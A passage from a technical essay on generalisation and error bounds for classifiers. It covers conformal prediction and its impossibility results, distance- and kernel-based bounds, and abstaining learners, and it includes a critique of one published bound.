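If the true error is at most 0.01, a group that makes up 10% of the inputs has an error rate of at most 0.1, and one that makes up 5% has an error rate of at most 0.2. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 1, so the model may be wrong on every input in the group.

An upper bound on the overall error limits the error on each class less tightly than the true overall error does. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 holds 10% of the images, so the nearest-neighbour bound of 13.0% for a ResNet-18 could hold even if the network misclassified every image of one class. Even a bound of 7.4% allows an error rate of 74% on one class.

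These limits are weak because they hold for every group at once, including groups assembled from the model's mistakes. Testing on a group named in advance gives a much tighter limit, as with the papaya variety that made up only 3% of the crop.

### Uneven errors and single decisions

If every input has a fixed correct label, a classifier is right at some inputs and wrong at others, so its error trivially varies across inputs. This variation is useful only if the errors correlate with something the user can observe. If the errors follow no pattern, no measurement of the input helps to find them, and the average error rate is the best available estimate for each prediction. Ji and colleagues report that their input-dependent measure of unreliability performs competitively at detecting misclassified images, so image classifiers' errors do follow some measurable pattern.

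The premise that people act on single predictions is true of a doctor with a patient, but not of everyone who uses a bound. A postal service that sorts a million letters a day with a true error of 0.01 should expect about 10,000 misrouted letters a day. It can choose between two sorting models by comparing these totals, without knowing which letters will be misrouted. Explaining generalisation does not require statements about single inputs either, because the test errors that puzzled Zhang and colleagues were averages.

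If someone knows only that an input comes from D, the true error is the right probability that the model errs on that input. When the true error is 3%, a visitor who takes a papaya from a sack without looking can correctly expect the model to err on it with probability 3%. That figure becomes questionable once the visitor sees the papaya's colour and softness, because the model may do worse on similar papayas. So the objection applies to people who can see the input and can still decide whether to rely on the prediction.

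### What error at an input can mean

A trained classifier always returns the same label for the same input. If the correct label is also fixed, the classifier's error on that input is either 0 or 1, so any valid upper bound below 1 would prove the prediction correct. The error on a single input can be a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only if something varies, and papers differ in what they allow to vary.

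Colour and softness do not determine a papaya's taste, so suppose that 90% of the papayas with exactly this colour and softness are tasty. The visitor's classifier predicts "tasty" for these papayas. Other training samples would have produced other classifiers, and 80% of those classifiers would also predict "tasty".

If only the label varies, the error is 10%, because 10% of such papayas taste bad. The visitor would most like to know this figure, but estimating it directly requires many papayas with identical features, and no two papayas are identical when the features are continuous.

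If the training sample also varies, the chance of an error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. This figure describes the training method at that input. Another visitor whose classifier predicts "not tasty" for the same papaya would get the same 26%, although that classifier is wrong 90% of the time on that papaya.

If the input varies within a region, the error is the classifier's average error over papayas of similar colour and softness, which could be 5%. This figure describes the visitor's own classifier, and held-out examples from the region can estimate it. However, the figure depends on where the region ends, and the group calculation applies again inside it, since a classifier with 5% error over a region could still fail on every papaya in a twentieth of it. Ji and colleagues adopt this regional meaning, starting from the network's activation regions.

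These figures can differ widely at the same input, so two input-dependent bounds may have different values and both be correct. Anyone giving a guarantee for single inputs has to state which source of randomness its probability refers to.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, is the best-developed theory of guarantees for predictions on new inputs. It returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability 1 − α.

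*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with split conformal prediction, which trains a model on one part of the data and keeps n examples for calibration. A score s(x, y) measures how badly the label y fits the input x according to the model. One common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to y. The method scores each calibration example with its correct label and sets the cutoff at the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the cutoff.

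With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.8. If the model assigns a photograph the probabilities 0.7 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "ship", the scores are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, and the prediction set is {cat, dog}.

The guarantee holds because the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new example with its correct label are independent draws from one distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct label when the rank is at most 90, which has probability 90%. The proof makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the sets will be large. The proof also works if the examples are only exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability.

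The prediction set changes with the input, but the guaranteed probability does not. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the consequence with a doctor who tells each patient, on the basis of age, family history and symptoms, that their blood pressure should fall by 10 to 15 mmHg. If such statements come with a 95% guarantee, they are right for 95% of patients on average. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that such patients make up at most 5% of those who come to the clinic. Statisticians call the average guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require a probability of 95% for each patient separately:

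P(Y is in C(X) given X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x.

Here C(x) is the prediction set at x. The probability covers both the draw of the training data and the label at x, so it combines two of the meanings above, as the 26% figure in the papaya example does.

In this literature, "conditional" coverage can also mean coverage given the calibration sample, still averaged over inputs. An unlucky calibration sample produces sets with coverage below 1 − α. According to *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026), if the scores are continuous, coverage given the calibration sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For n = 99 calibration examples and k = 90, its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.03.

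### Why no useful guarantee holds at every input

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful form of conditional coverage is possible when inputs are continuous. In the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, if a method has conditional coverage for every distribution, then it includes each label at each input with probability at least 1 − α whenever no single input has positive probability. Such a method is no better than one that ignores the data and returns all labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

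The proof changes labels where the training sample cannot reveal the change. Take any label y and divide the inputs into cells, each with probability at most ε under D. Choose one cell, and let D′ be D with every input in that cell labelled y. The guarantee also holds for D′, so when the training data come from D′, the method must include y with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input in the cell.

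A sample of n examples misses the cell with probability at least 1 − nε, and samples that miss it are equally likely under D and D′. The probability of any outcome of the method therefore differs by at most nε between the two distributions. So under D, for almost every input in the cell, the method includes y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. With 50,000 examples and cells of probability one in a billion, nε is 0.00005, and smaller cells make it as small as we like. The same argument applies to every cell and every label, so with ten labels and α = 0.1, the prediction sets contain at least nine labels on average.

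Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, shrink the cell to a single point x₀ and replace the label there with one chosen uniformly at random. The sample contains x₀ with probability zero, so the method cannot respond to the change. Its set at x₀ must therefore contain a random label with probability at least 1 − α, so its average size must be at least 1 − α times the number of labels. When labels are real numbers, as in the blood-pressure example, the expected length of the set is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the length itself is infinite with probability at least 1 − α, so the infinite average is not due to a few rare samples.

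The theorem also rules out a method that returns small sets when D is well behaved and large ones when it is not. The altered distribution D′ produces nearly the same samples as D, so a method that must be safe under D′ has to return equally large sets under D, however smooth D is. The memorising classifier caused the same difficulty earlier, because its errors also lie where the training sample has no examples.

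The theorem also limits methods that label a model's predictions as reliable. Suppose that, for every distribution and at almost every input, a method certifies a wrong prediction with probability at most α. We can convert its output into prediction sets by replacing each certified prediction with a set containing only that label, and any other prediction with the set of all K labels. These sets have conditional coverage, so their average size at each input is at least (1 − α)K. If the method certifies with probability p at some input, the average size there is p + (1 − p)K, so p is at most αK/(K − 1). For ten labels and α = 0.05, the method can certify at most about 5.6% of the time at a given input, even if that input is a clear photograph.

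Discrete inputs are a formal exception. If the input can take only a few values, the method can compute a separate cutoff for each value, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage at every one. Digital photographs are also discrete, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible values. Hardly any of them will appear in the calibration data, and for a value that does not appear, the cutoff is infinite and the set contains every label.

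The average guarantee is unaffected. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) stresses that the impossibility concerns only conditional coverage that must hold for every distribution. In some problems, the average guarantee fails too. One example is predicting the difference a treatment makes to one person, where nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) proves that distribution-free prediction sets for this difference must have infinite expected length, even if there are no input features.

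### Every group above a minimum size

A natural compromise is to require coverage in every group above some size instead of for each single input. Barber and colleagues require coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that holds at least a share δ of the inputs. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a method would have to be right for at least 95% of the patients in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

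The group calculation gives one way to do this. If the sets miss the correct label with probability at most αδ on average, they miss it with probability at most α in every group of share δ. Here αδ is 0.005, so the doctor could use ordinary conformal prediction at the 99.5% level. The intervals would be wider for every patient and wouldn't show which patients are hard to predict.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. For any distribution with continuous inputs, the expected length of the intervals is at least that of the shortest intervals with average coverage 1 − αδ, apart from a small reduction that a method can achieve by sometimes returning an empty set. The requirement is hard to meet because a group can be any set of inputs, including one made of many tiny scattered pieces that no method can distinguish from their surroundings using a sample.

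How much longer the intervals must be depends on the noise. If outcomes vary around their mean with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a 95% interval extends 1.96σ to each side and a 99.5% interval 2.81σ. In this case, occasionally returning an empty set does not reduce the average length, so protecting every group of 10%, which requires 99.5% coverage, makes the intervals 43% longer. Protecting every group of 1% requires 99.95% coverage and makes them 78% longer. These increases may be acceptable, although they would be larger if the noise had more frequent extreme values. But this method achieves its coverage by lengthening the intervals for all inputs, whereas Ji and colleagues asked for a way to tell inputs apart.

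### Groups fixed in advance

A much stronger guarantee is possible if the groups are fixed before anyone sees the calibration data. For groups that do not overlap, the method computes a separate cutoff from the calibration examples in each group. The new example and the calibration examples in its group are still exchangeable, so the rank argument still applies and gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every group.

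The main drawback is that small groups may have too few calibration examples. A group needs at least 1/α − 1 of them for a finite cutoff, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, its prediction set contains every label. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) applies the method to groups of survey respondents with between 32 and 355 calibration examples. At a target of 90%, the rank argument gives average coverage of 30/33, or 90.9%, in the smallest group and 321/356, or 90.2%, in the largest. (The 93.0% and 90.3% that the paper calls floors are upper limits.) The groups differ more in how much coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. By the Beta distribution above, its standard deviation is about 5 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.6 in the largest.

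The groups may also depend on the unknown label. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* describes a method that tests each candidate label against the cutoff for the group the example would belong to if that label were correct. A hospital could then guarantee coverage separately for patients with and without a disease, before knowing which patients have it. The average guarantee also holds if the group proportions change, provided the scores within each group keep the same distribution.

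Much of the recent work concerns overlapping groups, such as patients grouped by age, sex and medical history. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) restates conditional coverage in terms of weights. It gives each input x a non-negative weight f(x) and takes the weighted average of the difference between actual coverage and 1 − α. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if this average is zero for every bounded weight function f. A group corresponds to a function that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. No useful method can satisfy the condition for every function, so the relaxed version requires it only for a chosen collection of functions and allows a small tolerance.

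*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) uses weighted sums of d fixed functions, such as group indicators or smooth functions of age. The cutoff is one of these sums, so it varies with the input. The paper cites a 2025 result by Gibbs and others that limits the deviation from the target coverage to at most Kd/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples and K is the largest value of the weight function. If weights average to 1, K is 10 for a group with 10% of the inputs and 100 for a group with 1%. With 20 functions and 10,000 calibration examples, the deviation is at most 0.02 for the larger group and 0.2 for the smaller, so the smaller group's coverage could be 70% when the target is 90%. The paper's own bounds on average coverage shrink as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n of the earlier result.

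Simulations suggest that such methods work when the list of groups is right. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) defines four overlapping groups of six-feature inputs, and some of the groups have curved boundaries. Its own method and an earlier one receive the groups in advance, and both come close to the target coverage in each group. Plain split conformal prediction does worse, as does a method that gives more weight to calibration examples near the new input but does not use the groups.

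A user who cannot list the relevant groups can specify a family of them. Barber and colleagues consider all balls in the input space, where each ball represents patients similar to a given patient. Their method computes a cutoff for every ball that contains the new input and enough calibration examples, then uses the largest cutoff. Whether the intervals are useful depends on the VC dimension of the family, which is d + 1 for balls in d dimensions. If this dimension is far below δn/ln²n, the intervals are close to the best of their kind that knowledge of D would allow. If it is at least 2n + 2, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee requires intervals as wide as those needed to protect every group.

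For patients with six recorded features, the VC dimension is 7. With 50,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, δn/ln²n is about 43, so useful intervals are plausible, although the theorem does not specify its constants. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so the VC dimension is 3,073. Raising δn/ln²n to that value would take nearly eight million calibration examples. The negative result applies only up to 1,535 examples, so neither theorem shows whether useful intervals are possible with 50,000 images.

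### What an assumption buys

Coverage at every input is possible if D belongs to a sufficiently narrow family. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of linear regression, where the outcome is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. The standard interval has exactly the stated coverage at every x. Its half-width is proportional to √(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x), where X is the matrix of training inputs, so the interval is wider for inputs far from the training data.

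Suppose there is one feature, the line passes through the origin, and the squares of 100 training inputs add up to 100. The factor is then √(1 + x²/100), which is 1.005 at x = 1 and 3.16 at x = 30. There may be no training example near x = 30. The guarantee still holds there because the linear model excludes the altered distribution D′ from the impossibility proof. Changing the outcomes in only one small cell would make the function non-linear. If the true relation bends between 1 and 30, the interval at x = 30 can miss almost every time, and data from around x = 1 may not reveal the bend.

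Smoothness is a weaker assumption, and it gives weaker results. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) states the alternatives: a useful method for single inputs must either impose structure on the distribution or settle for a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows. For inputs with d coordinates and a distribution with smoothness s, it gives more weight to nearby calibration examples and obtains a coverage error of order

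(ln n / n)^(s/(2s + d)).

With s = 1 and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.17 for two coordinates, ignoring constants. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.998, which is too large to guarantee anything. The paper keeps the average guarantee as its main framework, partly because that guarantee also works for inputs with many coordinates.

Ji and colleagues are therefore right that a user cannot tell from a single number which predictions to trust, but replacing that number takes more than a better proof. A bound that changes with the input needs either a reason why the labels in a small cell without training examples must match what the rest of the data suggest, or it must limit the average error over regions large enough to contain data.

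## Bounds from distance to the training data and local smoothness

The impossibility proof for single inputs changes the labels in a small cell that contains no training points. Assuming that the correct answer can change only at a limited rate between inputs rules this out, because the labels in the cell must then resemble those around it. This assumption gives the simplest input-dependent bound.

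### The nearest training input

Let t(x) be the correct score at input x, without noise, and let f(x) be the network's score. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. Suppose that f has constant L_f and t has constant L_t. If a training input x_i lies at distance r from x, then

|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ |f(x_i) − t(x_i)| + (L_f + L_t) · r.

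The network's score changes by at most L_f · r between x_i and x, and the correct score changes by at most L_t · r. The error at x_i is known because the training sample contains t(x_i).

Suppose papayas have taste scores between −1 and 1, the network fits the training sample exactly, L_f = 2 and L_t = 1. For a new papaya at distance 0.1 from the nearest training papaya, the error is at most 0.3. At distance 1 the bound is 3, which is vacuous because two scores can differ by at most 2.

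The bound contains neither δ nor D. It holds for every input and every training sample, whether or not the examples are independent. The memorising classifier has no finite L_f, so it does not violate the bound.

The error can also be bounded without the network's Lipschitz constant L_f. A user who has the input x can run the network on it and use |f(x) − t(x_i)| + L_t · r, which is never larger than the bound that uses L_f. This helps because L_f is hard to compute for deep networks, and its usual upper bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms, is often very large.

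The target's constant L_t cannot be avoided in the same way, so the user has to assume a value for it. Two papayas at distance 0.1 whose scores differ by 0.5 show that L_t is at least 5, but no finite sample gives an upper limit, because the target could have a narrow spike between the training inputs.

Given the value of L_t, each training example restricts t(x) to an interval. If L_t is 2, a papaya with score 0.2 at distance 0.1 restricts t(x) to between 0 and 0.4, and another with score 0.6 at distance 0.15 restricts it to between 0.3 and 0.9. Together, they restrict t(x) to between 0.3 and 0.4. No method can narrow this range using only these two examples, because for every value in it, some function with Lipschitz constant 2 fits both examples and takes that value at x.

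For class labels, the assumption is that inputs of different classes are at least some distance s apart, so every input closer than s to a training input has the same label as that training input. If the labels are noisy, a single neighbour's label may be wrong, so a method has to average over several neighbours, some of which are further away.

### Distance in many dimensions

The bound is useful only if new inputs have close neighbours in the training sample. If 50,000 training inputs are spread uniformly over a unit square, the average distance from a new input to the nearest one is about 0.002. Halving this distance in d dimensions requires about 2^d times as many training inputs, which is 4 times as many in the plane and about 10^925 times as many in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

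If every coordinate of an image is an independent random number between 0 and 1, two such images are about 22.6 apart. The nearest of 50,000 training images is about 21.7 away from a new image, only 4% closer than a typical one. To certify any label, we would have to assume that the classes are at least 21.7 apart.

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs have similar colours, and many researchers think that photographs lie near a surface whose dimension is far smaller than the number of coordinates. The relevant d would then be the dimension of that surface. Even if d were only 20, halving the distance to the training data would take about a million times as many examples.

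### The power function

The nearest-neighbour bound doesn't account for how the other training inputs surround x, but kernel methods use all the training inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and a common choice is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between them. Each kernel defines a space of functions made up of the weighted sums Σ c_j k(·, z_j), with inputs z_j and weights c_j, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j), which tends to be large for functions that vary sharply.

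Suppose that the target t belongs to this space and that the labels have no noise. Let f be the function with the smallest norm that fits every training example. Its value at x is a weighted sum Σ w_i t(x_i), with weights that depend only on the inputs. In this space, the value of t at x equals the inner product of t with the function k(·, x). The error t(x) − f(x) is therefore the inner product of t with the remainder k(·, x) − Σ w_i k(·, x_i), which gives

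|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ P(x) · ‖t‖.

Here ‖t‖ is the norm of the target, and P(x), the norm of the remainder, is the power function. If K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and v is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, then

P(x)² = k(x, x) − vᵀK⁻¹v.

With a single training input at distance r from x, this is 1 − exp(−r²). The table also gives P(x) for two training inputs at the same distance on opposite sides of x.

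| Distance r | P(x), one training input | P(x), two on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

At distance 0.1, the second training input makes the bound about 14 times smaller, even though the distance to the nearest training input is unchanged. This is because the target is smooth, so the effects of its slope on the two sides largely cancel. The second input helps much less in 3,072 dimensions, because a pair of training inputs cancels the slope along only one line.

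At distance 3, the learned function is close to 0 and the bound is little stronger than |t(x)| ≤ ‖t‖, which holds for every function in this space, whatever the data.

P(x) depends only on the positions of the inputs, so it can be computed without the labels. The training sample does not, however, determine the norm of the target t. Adding a multiple of the remainder function from the derivation to t leaves the sample unchanged, because the remainder is 0 at every training input, but it changes the value at x and can make the norm arbitrarily large. The norm of the learned function therefore gives only a lower bound on ‖t‖. With this kernel, L_t is at most ‖t‖, so assuming an upper bound on the norm also limits how fast the target can change.

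Gaussian process regression assumes a probability distribution over targets instead of assuming a norm for the target. If the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process with kernel k, then P(x) is the standard deviation of t(x) given the training sample, and the interval f(x) ± 1.96 P(x) contains t(x) with probability 95%. This probability is over the draw of the target, a source of randomness that conformal prediction does not use.

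### When the kernel bound covers a network

In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler connected wide networks to kernel methods through the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's value for two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to the weights. With suitably scaled initial weights, the kernel stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity. Gradient descent on the squared loss then converges to the initial network f₀ plus the smallest-norm function that corrects its errors on the training sample. The power function bound applies to the resulting function, with ‖t − f₀‖ in place of ‖t‖.

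The result requires small training steps, training until the network fits the sample, and a target for which this norm is finite. Each weight must also move so little that the network's output stays almost linear in the weights. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel usually changes during training as the hidden layers adapt to the task, so the trained network generally differs from the smallest-norm fit for the initial kernel. A valid bound then needs an additional term that limits this difference at x, not just on average over inputs.

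### Moving the training sample onto the distribution

A bound on the average error can do without L_t, because an independent training sample shows how the labels vary. Hou, Kassraie and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport*, derive such a bound from the smoothness of the learned function. ("Instance" here means the learned function.)

The training set puts a weight of 1/n on each of its n examples, and the distribution D spreads the same total weight over all possible examples. Optimal transport moves the weight from the first arrangement to the second in the way that minimises the total of weight times distance moved. The losses at any two examples differ by at most a Lipschitz constant times the distance between them, so the generalisation gap is at most that constant times the minimum total. The distance is between pairs (x, y), so it includes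 the difference in labels, which is why the target does not have to be smooth.

Hou and colleagues carry out the move separately within regions that they fix without looking at the data. For region i, let n_i be the number of training examples in it, D_i its diameter and L_i the Lipschitz constant of the network inside it. For inputs with d coordinates, the main term of the bound is

(C · L_ℓ / n) · Σ_i n_i^(d/(d+1)) · max(1, L_i) · D_i,

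where L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and C depends on the dimension.

The local constants tighten the bound when a network is steep in only a few places. Suppose the constant is 100 in a region with 1% of the examples and 1 in all the others, and the regions have equal diameters. For large d, the weighted average is about 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1, or 2. A bound that used the global constant would have 100 instead.

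Two further terms limit the gain. One contains the global constant multiplied by √(ln(4/δ)/n). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this factor is about 0.009, so the constant of 100 still contributes 0.94 times the product of the largest diameter and L_ℓ. The other term is at least √(K/n) times the largest possible loss, where K is the number of regions. Splitting the range of each of 16 coordinates in half produces 65,536 regions, which puts √(K/n) above 1 with 50,000 examples.

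The dimension d also limits how much additional data can help. If there is only one region, the main term shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)). For 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.996 in 3,072 dimensions. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, Hou and colleagues prove that the surface's dimension determines the rate. For a 20-dimensional surface, the factor is 0.58. They also show that sufficiently smooth functions allow the faster rate 1/√n, but ReLU networks have kinks and so are not smooth enough.

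On simple regression and classification tasks, the reported bounds were of the same order of magnitude as the training error, even for small samples. The bounds did not increase sharply with network size, and they responded to weight decay and early stopping.

### A nearest-neighbour bound that needs the test labels

Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, start from a bound for single test examples. Let W be the network's first weight matrix and L_g the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network. If the network fits the training example (x_i, y_i) exactly, its error on a test example (x, y) satisfies

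|f(x) − y| ≤ L_g · |W(x − x_i)| + |y − y_i|.

For each test example, the bound uses the training example that minimises the sum of the two distances, then averages the squares of these sums over the test set. The inequality contains the actual difference between the labels, so it requires no assumption about the target. The test set may even come from another distribution, such as apples and oranges from a different country.

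However, computing the bound requires the test labels, which are enough to compute the test error directly. For an unlabelled input, |y − y_i| is unknown, and bounding it requires the same assumption about the target as before. The inequality is therefore useful for relating the test error to the geometry of the data, but it cannot certify a prediction.

Bapu and colleagues also construct networks for which the bound does not depend on width or depth. They assume that the training inputs are linearly independent, so there are no more training examples than input coordinates. The first layer then maps each training input to its label, and the later layers copy the result. With non-negative labels, such a network is linear regression with negative outputs set to zero, so it is unsurprising that adding layers does not change the bound.

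Bapu and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of 784 units and a test set of 20 images. For training samples of 20 to 200 images, the bound was on average 1.22 times the test error of the constructed networks. Networks trained from random weights, which is the usual procedure, had bounds 34.5 times their test error. Bapu and colleagues attribute this larger ratio to the norm they use as an upper limit on L_g.

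They also state that a network with zero training loss ignores any part of a test image that no combination of training images can reproduce, which they regard as a key reason for the absence of overfitting. This is true of the constructed networks but not of every network with zero training loss, because adding to W a component that gives 0 on every training image leaves the loss at zero. Plain gradient descent never removes such a component from random initial weights, because its updates to W are combinations of training images.

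### Local robustness

The next group of bounds depends on how much the loss changes within a region and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. In 2012 Xu and Mannor divided the space of examples into regions and let ε be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any possible example in the same region. The true error is at most the sum of the training error, ε and a slack that depends on the number of regions.

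When the loss counts errors, ε is usually useless, because it is 1 if a region contains both a correctly classified training example and even one point that the network misclassifies. The bound is then vacuous. *Gentle robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) proves that this happens even for the best possible classifier when the classes overlap.

They replace the maximum over all regions by an average. Let ε_i be the largest change in loss within region i, and let n_i/n be the region's share of the training sample. Then

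L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + Σ_i (n_i/n) · ε_i + slack.

The memorising classifier has loss 0 at each training example and loss 1 right beside it, so ε_i is 1 in every region that contains a training example, and the bound correctly exceeds 1. A second version uses the average change in each region instead of the largest. A third replaces both the training error and the changes with the network's true error rate in each region.

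Than and colleagues evaluated all of these on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 regions around randomly chosen validation images. The table gives the results for two of the networks.

| Quantity | ResNet-18 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.302 | 0.159 |
| Bound with largest change in any region | 1.527 | 1.345 |
| Bound with largest change in each region, averaged | 1.527 | 1.342 |
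| Bound with average change in each region | 0.917 | 0.551 |
| Bound with error rate in each region | 0.625 | 0.444 |

Averaging the largest changes hardly helps, because regions this coarse nearly all contain both right and wrong predictions. The last two versions are below 1, but they contain quantities that depend on D. Than and colleagues estimated these from the 50,000 validation images and acknowledge that the estimates may not reflect the true values well.

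For ResNet-18, the estimated regional error rates average 0.310, close to the ordinary test error, and the slack adds 0.315, giving a bound of 0.625. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same validation images at the same 99% confidence, would bound the true error by about 0.309. The regional bound shows where the errors are because it includes a separate error rate for each region, but those rates are estimated from held-out data and have no confidence margins of their own.

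### A certificate that the memorising classifier refutes

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to remove the need for held-out data. They report error bounds, computed from the training sample and a partition into 200 regions, for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, some with more than 600 million weights. For one large vision transformer with a test error of 20%, their best bound is 30%. If correct, these bounds would be a large improvement on the norm-based ones.

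Their first theorem allows the network h to depend on the training sample and makes no assumption about the training method. With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, for error counts,

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( u ln(1/δ₁) / 2n² ) + g.

Here u = γn + γ²n² Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability of region i and γ ≥ 1 is a constant that the user chooses. The term g depends on δ₂ and on the number of training examples and the network's error rate in each region.

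We can apply the theorem to the memorising classifier with a million examples, 1,000 equally likely regions, γ = 2 and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05. The training error is 0, the square-root term is about 0.08, and g is at most about 0.29, even with an error rate of 1 in every region. The theorem therefore limits the true error to 0.37 with probability at least 90%, but the true error is 1 whichever training sample is drawn.

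The computable version of the bound, which Than and Phan use for ImageNet, has the same problem. With regions around random points of the input space, the bound is each network's training error plus 36.65 percentage points, because the added term depends only on how many images fall into each region. A classifier that memorised the training data would have zero training error and so a bound of 36.65%, lower than the bound for any of the 30 networks.

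An ordinary trained network also contradicts the theorem. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network to 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet images with random labels. Changing the labels does not move any image to another region, so the bound would be the 4.8% training error plus 36.65%, or about 41%. The true error is 99.9%, because the labels are random across 1,000 classes.

The mistake occurs where the proof compares the training error in each region with the true error rate there. The proof conditions on the learned network and then takes the expected loss of each training example in a region to be the network's true error rate in that region. This is correct for a network chosen independently of the sample, but a learned network depends on its training examples. The memorising classifier, for instance, has a loss of 0 on each of its training examples, although its true error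 rate in the region is 1. The June 2026 revision still contains the faulty step.

The theorem therefore does not hold for networks trained on the sample used to compute the bound, and none of the 30 certificates has a valid proof. The certified values lie above the measured test errors, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The step would be valid for a network fixed before the sample was drawn, but for such a network Hoeffding's inequality with a million examples has a slack of only about 0.0012. Bazinet and colleagues raise a separate objection, that the guarantees are vacuous.

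Than and Phan also report that one quantity in their theorem, a weighted sum of the regional error rates, has a correlation of 0.986 with the test error across six networks. They calculated the regional error rates from the ImageNet validation set, and the test error is itself a weighted sum of those rates with different weights, so a high correlation is expected. The terms that their first theorem adds to the training error had a correlation of 0.99 with the test error when the regional error rates came from the validation set, and 0.793 when they came from the training set. The training error alone had a correlation of 0.790.

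## Guarantees for single predictions when the model may abstain

A distance bound has a value at every input, though that value may be vacuous. A method that may abstain has an easier task, because it only needs to find some inputs where its prediction must be right. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) defines a learner that produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The program is reliable if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so the paper also requires the program to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, it answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from D.

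One method keeps every function in the class that fits the training sample, instead of picking one. If all these functions give a new input the same label, the method outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". If the true rule belongs to the class and the training labels are correct, the true rule is among the functions kept, so any unanimous label is correct. The inputs on which all these functions agree form the agreement region.

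Rivest and Sloan needed reliability because they wanted to teach complicated rules in stages. In their example, a teacher splits the US tax law definition of a dependant into simple sub-rules and teaches one per lesson. Later lessons build on the learner's answers from earlier ones, so mistakes could accumulate. The learner therefore uses only the examples for which it is certain of every earlier answer.

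### A threshold on softness

Suppose a papaya is tasty exactly when its softness reaches some unknown threshold. In the visitor's sample, every papaya with softness up to 0.4 tasted bad and every papaya from 0.7 upwards tasted good. Any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.7 fits this sample. A papaya of softness 0.55 is tasty under some of these thresholds but not others, so the method abstains on it. A papaya of softness 0.9 is tasty under all of them, and so is one of softness 1,000.

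The certificate at 1,000 contains no δ and does not depend on D, so it also holds for a papaya from another island. A bound based on distance would be vacuous that far from the data, but the threshold assumption determines the label of every papaya softer than 0.7.

The distribution affects only how often the method abstains. A fresh papaya from D falls into the gap only if it is the softest bad papaya or the firmest tasty one among all m + 1 papayas, counting the m in the sample. Each of the m + 1 is equally likely to be the fresh one, so the probability of abstaining is at most 2/(m + 1). With 50,000 examples, this bound is about 0.004%.

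The certificates fail if either assumption is false. If papayas softer than 2 are rotten, the true rule is not a threshold and the certificate at 1,000 is wrong. The visitor cannot detect this from a sample with no papaya softer than 1. If the true threshold is 0.8 and the visitor recorded the papaya of softness 0.7 as tasty by mistake, the method wrongly certifies a papaya of softness 0.75 as tasty. Certainty at single inputs is possible here because the threshold assumption excludes the memorising classifier and the small relabelled cells used in the impossibility proof for single inputs.

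### How much a reliable method must abstain
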